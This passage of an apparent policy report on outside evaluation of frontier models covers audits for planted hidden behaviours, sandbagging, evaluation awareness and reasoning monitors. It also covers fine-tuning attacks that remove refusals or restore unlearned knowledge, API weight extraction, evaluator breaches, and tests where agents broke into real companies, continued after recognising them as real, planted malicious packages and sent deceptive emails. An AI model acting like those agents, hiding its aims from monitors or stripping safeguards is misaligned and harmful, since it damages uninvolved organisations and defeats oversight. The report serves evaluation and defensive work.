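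*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a bias towards Russian interests or a habit of inventing citations. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

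| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the agent needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text only | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text | Text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn | Text outside the chat format | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the answer | Control of the answer's first words | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Changes to activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write many different prompts. Without that help, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often ignored the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it.

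Ordinary chat was enough to find conspicuous behaviours such as flattery, but it often missed those that appeared only in particular situations. For example, some models criticised AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. In one group of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with prefilling. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when the target model wrote the user's turn, but none of the internal tools helped.

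The results also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. When models had learned it from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When those models had the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone. The most difficult models had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training. On these, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

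Training a model not to talk about its behaviour also made the tools that read its internals less useful. This counts against the claim that activations are hard to disguise, and equally against the conclusion that prompts will always be enough.

Part of the weakness came from the investigating agent. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. In another case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the planted cheating. Skilled people might use the same tools better, as the three winning teams in Anthropic's game may have done.

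"Black-box" access in these studies also includes more than many API customers get. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, call having the model continue a partly written user turn non-standard. Testing through ordinary chat access, which is closest to what an API-only evaluator might receive, found about a third of the planted behaviours in AuditBench. A developer could allow the more successful methods without exposing any internal values.

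### How far the experiments carry over

The experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and researchers had planted the fault in every case. These conditions can favour either side of the argument.

Narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word model without mixing in unrelated conversations, and internal tools did unrealistically well on it. Once they added such conversations, the tools' advantage largely disappeared. An aim that develops gradually over a long training process may be more spread out and harder to see.

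Prompts are also well suited to drawing out planted secrets, because these can usually be stated in a sentence. The prompt "My secret is:" works well on a model that has learned a particular secret, but it may work badly on a model with a vague tendency to seek influence that nobody ever described to it.

Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models directly to sandbag, which may make them harder to detect than models that learn to sandbag by accident. A model that sandbags strategically might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might adapt to the evaluator's methods in ways that a password-locked model cannot. None of these experiments measured evaluation awareness, which is Apollo's main concern.

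The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an evaluator would catch a hidden fault in a frontier model. The evidence that faults can be hidden at all applies better to frontier models. If a red team of three or four people can make a 70-billion-parameter model hide its ability without leaving signs in its transcripts, there is little reason to think a larger model could not do the same.

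There is less evidence from frontier models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with an agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel. The agent had found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in other models, and in Opus 4 it found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into talk of "spiritual bliss". Prompts can therefore reveal unexpected behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts the agent produced. The best evidence for tools that examine a model's internals is Anthropic's measurement of unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview, which no black-box method in these studies measured.

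For now, an evaluator who suspects sandbagging would probably learn more from fine-tuning the model and having better control of the text than from a week studying unfamiliar activations. The case for internal access is stronger when the evaluator wants to know whether a model recognises a test without saying so.

### What visible reasoning can replace

Raw chain of thought can partly help with this, because it shows when a model's reasoning mentions being in a test. If evaluators were also allowed to edit the reasoning, they could repeat Apollo's experiment on o3 and measure how much the model's stated belief that it is being tested changes its behaviour.

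Reading a model's reasoning can't replace examining its internals when the model does not write the relevant thought down. Cedar's reasoning revealed nothing because it had learned to imitate a weaker model directly, without having to plan each failure. More capable models may also reveal less in their reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a harmful side task, earlier Claude models tended to mention the side task in their reasoning, but according to thezvi, Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this.

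Reasoning might also contain a code that means something to the model but not to the reader. Anthropic checked for this by training on paraphrased reasoning, which should destroy any code that depends on exact wording. Performance did not fall, so the model did not seem to need such a code. But the check used competition maths problems, and thezvi objects that a model has nothing to hide on those. An outside evaluator who can only read the reasoning could not run this check.

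A drop in how often models say they are being tested is particularly hard to interpret. According to thezvi, AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than Opus 4.5 but was better at recognising one when asked. Such remarks may be most common in models that are capable enough to notice a test but not to avoid mentioning it. Evaluators can ask the model directly, as AISI did, and need only an API to do so. However, a model can answer falsely to hide that it suspects a test.

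## Judging the harm of weights that others can modify

In AISI's sandbagging experiment, fine-tuning brought out abilities that prompting had not. Whether an evaluator should count such abilities against a model depends on how people will get access to it. If the developer hosts the model, users control only what they send, and safeguards can block the replies. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, anyone with the file can retrain the model and run it without the developer's filters.

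### Two definitions of harm

For a hosted model, the relevant harm is the worst result a user can get past the safeguards:

H_hosted = max over x of h(S(M, x))

Here M is the model, x is anything a user can send, S(M, x) is the reply that gets through the safeguards, and h scores how dangerous that reply is.

An attacker with the weights can choose the model as well as the input:

H_weights(B) = max over M′ and x of h(M′(x)), where cost(M → M′) ≤ B

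M′ is any model the attacker can make from M within a budget B, which covers computing, data and skilled labour. S disappears because the attacker runs the model without the developer's filters. Leaving the model unchanged uses none of B, so for anyone who has the resources to run it, H_weights is at least as high as the harm of the unfiltered model.

The scores below are invented for illustration. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release if it scores 60 or more out of 100 on a biology test.

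| Version of the model | Illustrative score | Illustrative cost to an attacker with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with refusals and filters, ordinary prompts | 5 | not applicable |
| Hosted, best jailbreak | 20 | not applicable |
| Helpful-only | 50 | $500 |
| Fine-tuned on biology | 65 | $1 million |

H_hosted is 20, so the developer can offer the model through an API. H_weights is 50 for an attacker with $500 but 65 for one with $1 million, so publishing the weights would exceed the threshold. An evaluator who tested only the helpful-only version would measure 50 and wrongly conclude that publication was safe.

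Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They would assess a hosted model as the provider intends to run it, and open weights by what a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights.

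They divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. Ordinary users do not need the other groups' skills, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for anyone to download. The budget B should therefore be that of the richest attacker who might republish the model, even if most attackers have far less. Such versions already circulate, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports almost no guardrails on open-weight models modified to stop refusing requests.

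Tse and colleagues also want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than models hosted by their developers. This lower threshold makes sense if the evaluator tests the model as released, since attackers can improve it. If the evaluator has already fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, lowering the threshold to account for those improvements would count the same risk twice. A smaller reduction could still be justified because more people can use the model and nobody can recall it.

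### Modifying a model to test it

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model by "unlearning", which is further training meant to make it forget a subject. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning removes the knowledge in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and saved eight checkpoints from each method. They also included one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65.

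They attacked each model in 11 ways and measured how much its score rose on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by changing its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

The two kinds of attack performed quite differently on the best checkpoints from four of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

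| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting looked almost perfect when tested only with prompts. Two of the five prompt attacks used the model's gradients to find effective wording, which an ordinary API user could not do. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but it badly damaged the model, whose conversation score fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10.

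The knowledge returned quickly. A single training step (one update to the weights) on a small batch of harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The paper says that all its fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but its appendix lists some with 25 or 50, a discrepancy that doesn't affect the single-step result.

Che and colleagues also asked whether evaluators could use tampering to anticipate the risk from unforeseen prompt attacks. The five prompt attacks could stand in for unforeseen ones because developers had not trained their defences against them. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. AISI also contributed an attack that most of the researchers could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

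So a model that withstands fine-tuning will probably withstand new prompts too. But the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because almost all the models were checkpoints from eight training runs on one small model. The success of tampering on the multiple-choice test was also a poor predictor of how the models would do on a different biology test, from AISI.

Conversely, a fine-tuning result can't be used to estimate H_hosted. The model with representation rerouting scored 66% after fine-tuning but only 28% under the best prompt attack, so a developer that plans to host such a model without offering fine-tuning would greatly overestimate H_hosted by using the higher figure. Che and colleagues compare tampering to testing a building under more weight than it will have to carry. That is a reasonable way to set a safety margin, but a margin of 38 points could keep a useful model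 from the public for no good reason.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million for computing. The attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train this one much further.

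The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little effect on its general abilities. For biology, they then gave it a web browser and trained it on biology tasks, including finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

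OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about the release. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second is whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can already do in biology.

For the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was worse than human experts at correcting protocols.

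The released version's scores can be misleading. On a test that asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, but stayed below o3's. Every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges, which may be practical only where failed attempts go unnoticed.

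For the second question, the researchers compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of the four open models in biology, though often by a small margin. The researchers had not fine-tuned the other three, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. Even so, they warned that successive releases could each add little but together reach a dangerous level.

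Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An outside evaluator could therefore have learned much of what the study found by using a helpful-only version with a browser through an ordinary API. This would not work for a model trained to unlearn knowledge, like the models of Che and colleagues, because removing its refusals would not bring the knowledge back.

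The study may still have underestimated the worst case. Its training data was small, its scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers also have years to find better methods, and computing may get cheaper. B is therefore hard to estimate at the time of release.

Tse and colleagues consider filtering the original training data a more promising defence than unlearning, because a user cannot reactivate something the model never learned. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning much better. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Halving a dataset is a weak test of this defence, since a model can learn a great deal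 from the half that remains.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method. METR (2025) published its account that October. It had received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, that had undergone similar training. It then met the researchers. METR judged the design of the experiment but did not rerun the experiment or decide whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

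OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it adopted nine, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. At METR's urging, OpenAI added training data on faulty biology protocols and reran a corrected version of the protocol test. This test mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

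The two sides did not settle what score would count as High. OpenAI first said it used a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the level at which OpenAI would have kept the weights private.

METR also pointed out a case outside the review's scope. A biology company with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which others could then build on. Tse and colleagues describe the same route from rich to poor users, but in METR's case nobody in the first step intends harm.

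METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, as it did for its report on GPT-5. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper. The review made the study better and more credible. It would have been stronger evidence if METR had been able to choose the attacks and see the thresholds.

### Tests of open models in 2026

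In April 2026, researchers from several institutions published an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, they found that the model had similar dual-use abilities to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused far fewer requests related to weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The researchers spent less than $500 on computing for their fine-tuning experiment, while OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had a computing budget at least 2,000 times as large.

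*TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit that runs a standard set of tampering attacks on open models. It measures both how harmful a model's answers become and how much general ability the model keeps. The second measure matters because an attacker gains little from a model that complies with every request but no longer gives useful answers.

Some developers now offer a model through an API before they publish its weights, which lets outsiders test it first. Z.AI let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of the model. Eleven days is enough for many tests of the hosted version, but evaluators can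 estimate H_weights before the weights are public only if the developer lets them fine-tune the model or fine-tunes it for them.

### How far a fine-tuning API can replace the weights

A hosted model that customers can fine-tune falls between the two definitions of harm, because customers can choose among modified versions of the model, but only those the service allows.

| Modification | Usual fine-tuning API | Copy of the weights |
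|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | Yes, if the data passes the filter | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | On selected models, if offered | Yes, with suitable software |
| Writing a new formula for the loss | Rarely | Yes |
| Removing or editing particular weights | No | Yes |
| Merging with another model | No | Yes |
| Changing activations as the model runs | No | Yes |

The missing rows matter less than they seem to, because fine-tuning, which an API can offer, gave the most cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve in the unlearning experiment. Changing activations and removing weights helped predict which models would be broken by prompts, but these methods generally recovered less knowledge than fine-tuning did.

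Reinforcement learning may be a bigger gap, since OpenAI relied on it in the gpt-oss study. When the researchers trained the cybersecurity model on example answers instead, its scores did not improve. An outside evaluator with a copy of the weights would still lack OpenAI's training software. If the developer runs the training for the evaluator, the test may come closer to the worst case than anything the evaluator could do alone.

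Filters on training data can cause a test through an API to miss harm that someone could do by modifying the weights. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers scan the examples and reject a dataset if too much of it looks harmful. An evaluator who wants to train away refusals may need such examples. If the service rejects them, the evaluator learns that the filter works but not what the model could do without it, and someone with the weights faces no filter. The evaluator may also replace the rejected data with milder examples, get a weaker model, and report a false negative.

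The filter does not always interfere. The biology papers that restored unlearned knowledge in a single step were harmless, so a filter that looks for dangerous content would probably accept them. Attackers also get some harmful training through by disguising it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI agent that inspects fine-tuning jobs, using eight attacks that basic scans of the training data could not detect. The agent caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

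Even with that false-alarm rate, most flagged jobs would be harmless if attacks were rare. If 100 of every 100,000 jobs were harmful, the agent would catch about 56 of them and also flag 999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. The other 44 or so attacks would go through, and the estimate of harm for a hosted model with a fine-tuning service should include them.

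An evaluator should therefore keep the filter on when testing what a customer could do with the model, and ask the developer to turn the filter off when testing what someone with the weights could do. Running both tests on the same model would also show how much protection the filter provides.

Evaluators can rely less and less on public fine-tuning services for either test. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will block existing customers from starting new jobs from 6 January 2027 onward. The service had already fallen behind OpenAI's newest models. According to a reply in the forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), the public documentation listed no GPT-5 family models for fine-tuning.

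Closing its public fine-tuning service makes OpenAI's hosted models safer, because customers lose a way to modify them, but it doesn't limit the harm a thief could do with the weights. An evaluator estimating that harm for a new OpenAI model will need a private arrangement with the company, and OpenAI will have to maintain the fine-tuning software for evaluators even though it no longer sells the service.

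## Leaks, theft and accidents during testing

Each evaluator that holds an API key or a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Tests can also go wrong without any theft. In 2026, AI agents undergoing tests attacked real organisations that were unconnected to those tests.

### Seven kinds of threat

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside testing into seven categories. They treat one of these, weaponisation (using a model to do real harm), as a possible outcome of the other six. The categories fit both an API key and a copy of the weights, though the study does not directly compare the two. The table applies them to someone who steals or misuses either one.

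| Threat | With an API key | With a copy of the weights | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Can train an imitation on the model's answers | Has the model itself | No |
| Capability reconstruction (learning how to build a similar model) | Can probe what the model does, but learns little about its training | Can study the architecture and internal values | No |
| Model manipulation | Can make an altered version if the key allows fine-tuning | Can remove safeguards or add a backdoor | Only for versions on its own servers |
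| Jailbreak | Can search for prompts that get past the safeguards | Can train away refusals and run the model without filters | Only for the hosted model |
| Accidental exposure | May reveal the key or saved answers | May reveal the whole model | Can replace the key, but cannot recall answers or weights |
| Credential compromise (theft of a key or login) | Can use the model until someone cancels the key | Can download the file if the login opens the place that stores it | Can cancel the key, but cannot recall the file |
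| Access persistence (access that outlasts the test) | Can go on using a forgotten key | Can go on using the copy indefinitely | Can make keys expire, but must trust the evaluator to delete a copy |

The harm a criminal can do with an API key depends on which version of the model it gives access to. A key to a helpful-only version with its classifiers off is nearly as useful for planning an attack as the weights would be, until someone cancels the key.

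Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. For model theft, they rate ordinary queries as a medium risk and reading the weights as a high one. For jailbreaks, they rate queries as a high risk and reading internal values as a medium one. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the attack, and people carry out jailbreaks by sending prompts. It doesn't mean that a jailbreak through an API does more damage.

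Permission to change a model's internal values gets the highest risk ratings overall, because an insider could plant a backdoor in the model that the public will later use. In this respect, giving evaluators a private copy is safer than letting them change the developer's own model on site, since altering a copy leaves the original intact. A developer can avoid this risk on site by giving visitors a separate copy to experiment on.

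The study gives its only high rating for capability reconstruction to training data, which reveals how the developer built the model. It rates both a key and the weights lower. Evaluators learn about training from questionnaires and interviews, so a developer that never shares its weights can still lose trade secrets if someone leaks or steals an evaluator's files.

Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and they describe the ratings as indicative. Many of their examples did not involve evaluators. To illustrate credential theft, they describe attackers who stole login tokens in 2025 from Drift, a chatbot connected to Salesforce, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. METR's incidents are more direct evidence of what can happen to an evaluator.

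### Recovering part of a model through its API

A user with only API access can extract a small part of a model's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) demonstrates this on models that OpenAI was selling at the time.

The attack used the last step of the model's computation, which turns a list of internal numbers into a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary:

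z = Wh

Here h is the list of internal numbers, W is a matrix of weights, and z is the list of logits. The length of h, called d, is the width of the model's layers. d is usually a few thousand or less in the models studied, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same d columns of W. If d were 2, the logits for a third prompt would always be a sum of multiples of the logits for the first two, however large the vocabulary. The researchers could find d by collecting logits for many prompts and counting how many of the lists were independent of one another. The same calculation recovers W, apart from a change of coordinates that cannot be determined from the logits.

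The APIs returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but customers could add a bias to any token's score. The researchers used this setting to push different tokens into the returned list, then corrected for the bias to work out the original scores.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the API for less than $20. The attack showed that the models' layers were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. The researchers also found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost less than $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission to try the attack, and OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make it harder.

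The researchers recovered only the last layer, which cannot run as a model without the others. The attack still explains why developers hesitate to offer settings that return detailed scores. A developer can limit these settings to a few evaluators, but anyone who steals an evaluator's key could then use them too.

### Distillation

Someone who wants a working copy of a model can use distillation, which means sending the model many prompts, saving its answers, and training another model to give similar ones. Distillation doesn't require log-probabilities or internal values. The copy has different weights and may do badly on subjects the prompts didn't cover, but it can gain useful abilities at a fraction of the original's cost.

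In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI alleged misuse of its API, not a break-in. The accusation does not prove that DeepSeek did this, but it shows that a leading developer thinks ordinary API access is enough for serious copying.

An evaluator's API key could be more useful for distillation than a customer's. If the key gives access to the raw chain of thought, a competitor can train a copy on the model's reasoning as well as its answers. If the model is unreleased, the competitor can also start copying it before its release.

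Hurel and colleagues suggest limiting access to what the agreed test requires, reviewing query patterns and banning distillation by contract. Query patterns can be hard to interpret because ordinary evaluation, like distillation, involves sending thousands of prompts and saving the answers. A contract gives the developer a remedy against a dishonest evaluator but does little to prevent theft by outsiders.

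### METR's stolen key

In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) published an account on 31 August.

A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app for reaching them was supposed to require a Google login, but AI had written much of its code, and a flaw silently disabled the login check. For several days, anyone on the internet could reach the agents.

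METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names related to AI. The attacker asked an agent to reveal its API key and added a login key that let them return to the server. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, so the stolen API key gave access only to models that were already public.

The attackers used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $30,000 a day. METR didn't lose that money, because the developer had provided the credits for free.

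The free credits made the theft harder to notice. METR received no bill, its budget did not run out, and it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. Its staff were also used to evaluations that consumed enormous numbers of tokens and to strange rate-limit errors from unreleased models. At the time, METR's usage dashboard did not show all users when requests were hitting the rate limit.

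The developer's servers handled every request the thief made. But according to METR, it was METR that recognised the extra use did not come from an evaluation and alerted the developer. Monitoring an API therefore provides less protection than it seems to, especially when a large evaluator's normal traffic looks much like a thief's.

METR revoked the researcher's access, stopped the server, replaced its keys and wiped the researcher's laptop after copying its contents for investigation. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings. Neither METR nor Calif found signs that the attacker had got any further.

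Replacing the key ended the theft. If the server had held the weights of an unreleased model, the attacker would have had several days to download them, and METR could not have recovered them.

### The exposed query endpoint

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR saw them use AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses. They also tried passwords leaked from other services and sent deceptive messages to staff.

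During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a read-only database endpoint through its public transcript viewer. The endpoint was meant to return only public material, but a bug also let visitors query unpublished evaluation data. The database should not have contained sensitive model outputs, but METR had put some there by mistake.

An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR took the endpoint offline and paid the researcher a bounty. The attackers had probed the endpoint in passing, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug or read private data. METR considered it highly unlikely that they had obtained the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to exploit the bug and find the right files without triggering an error message.

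That conclusion is plausible but depends on METR's records of the attack. METR expanded its logging of database queries afterwards, so its records of the attack were less complete than its current ones.

After the warning, METR shut down almost all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data. The shutdown took the faulty endpoint offline, but METR restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. The attackers did not try it again. METR later moved its public services to a separate environment so that a mistake in one could not expose internal data.

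The second incident exposed model outputs, which an evaluator has to store whether or not it holds the weights. These outputs can include hidden reasoning or dangerous answers from a model with its safeguards off. Keeping the weights at the developer does not protect these files, and nobody can recall them after a leak.

### How METR protects access

The month before the March theft, METR described its many existing security controls in a post. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They also say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer.

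Codenames protect against slips in conversation. METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry that appears on the display outside a meeting room, or a prediction market bet on a subject they have inside knowledge of. Even saying that METR does not have access to a particular model can help someone work out which one it does have. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations.

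Information barriers limit the damage if someone makes a mistake or steals a login. Only researchers who work on a model's evaluation can send it prompts or see its answers, and they keep the code for that evaluation in a private copy. The second incident showed that a barrier protects sensitive data only if someone has put the data behind it.

Staff must log in to METR's private network to reach a model. Their requests then pass through an internal proxy server, which checks that each one is authorized, so a login to one evaluation should not give access to every model METR can use. The key stolen in March was on a personal server, outside METR's infrastructure.

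METR sends logs from most of its systems to one monitoring service, which checks them for signs of stolen accounts and unauthorized access. If nobody resolves an alert within 12 hours, it goes to someone else. After the theft, METR worked to eliminate unhelpful alerts, added spending alerts where it could, and began monitoring for unusual use of keys. It also made its credentials expire sooner and introduced security reviews for apps that researchers want to make public.

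These measures suit an organisation that mainly has to protect keys and transcripts. METR hired a security lead only after the incidents and was still planning to hire a full-time security engineer. Its experience is a reason to be cautious about sending frontier weights to small evaluators, because a mistake like the one in March, which lost free credits, could lead to the theft of a developer's model if the evaluator held its weights.

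### Simulated targets and real companies

Tests of hacking ability can harm outsiders even when nobody steals anything. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during six runs.

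The runs used simulated networks from Irregular, a security-testing firm. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden text they had to retrieve.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach a fictional company and found a real one with the same name online. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In every run, it eventually identified the system as real but continued the attack.

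Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public software registry that it believed was part of the simulation. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model took the company's credentials and used them to get into more of the company's systems. The model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

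In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real. Only the newest model stopped by itself, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models were following instructions under false beliefs. This explanation fits most of what happened but is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after realising its target was real. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 went to unacceptable lengths to publish the package, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

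Models from other developers also attacked real systems from the same test environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Meta's models had compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. In a statement quoted on Willison's blog (2026), Meta blamed the attack by its model, Muse Spark, on a misconfiguration by Irregular.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

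The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and the company found them on 23 and 24 July. It could reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed an attack.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the incidents were hard to spot. An ordinary security monitor looks for hacking, but almost everything a model does in a hacking test is hacking, so the monitor has to distinguish an attack on the simulated company from one on a real company. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of turns. Developers also typically wanted results within 48 to 72 hours.

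Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but a rate that low can still matter. If runs were independent, 10,000 of them would have a 35% chance of including at least one attack on a real organisation. The 35% is only a rough guide, since four of the six runs came from the same scenario.

Irregular says its staff normally check that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but they missed this little-known domain. Checking only when the scenario is built would not be enough, because someone could register the name later.

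The firm's report gives no total number of incidents, as the cybersecurity news site The Record pointed out, so the scale of the problem is unclear. Irregular says the public disclosures stem from one issue in a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. Internet access may have been the shared cause, but fixing one company's name would not have prevented the other two incidents.

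### AISI's tests with live internet access

In an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, AISI ran agents 122 times in simulated networks and deliberately gave them internet access to download tools, as a real attacker could. It also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI (2026) reports partial results, in which AISI identified 19 events where models went beyond what it had authorised. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain what they could do on the open internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to these events.

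In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that a real system used the server.

According to The Record, Claude Mythos 5 invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers.

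On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. The evaluation had been running for three days by then. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

Without internet access, the test would have been less like a real attack. AISI might have kept some realism by allowing downloads only from approved sites, though a model could still misuse one of those sites. Preparing the tools in advance is safer, but it takes time, and the testers may leave out a tool the model would have used.

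### Changes after the accidents

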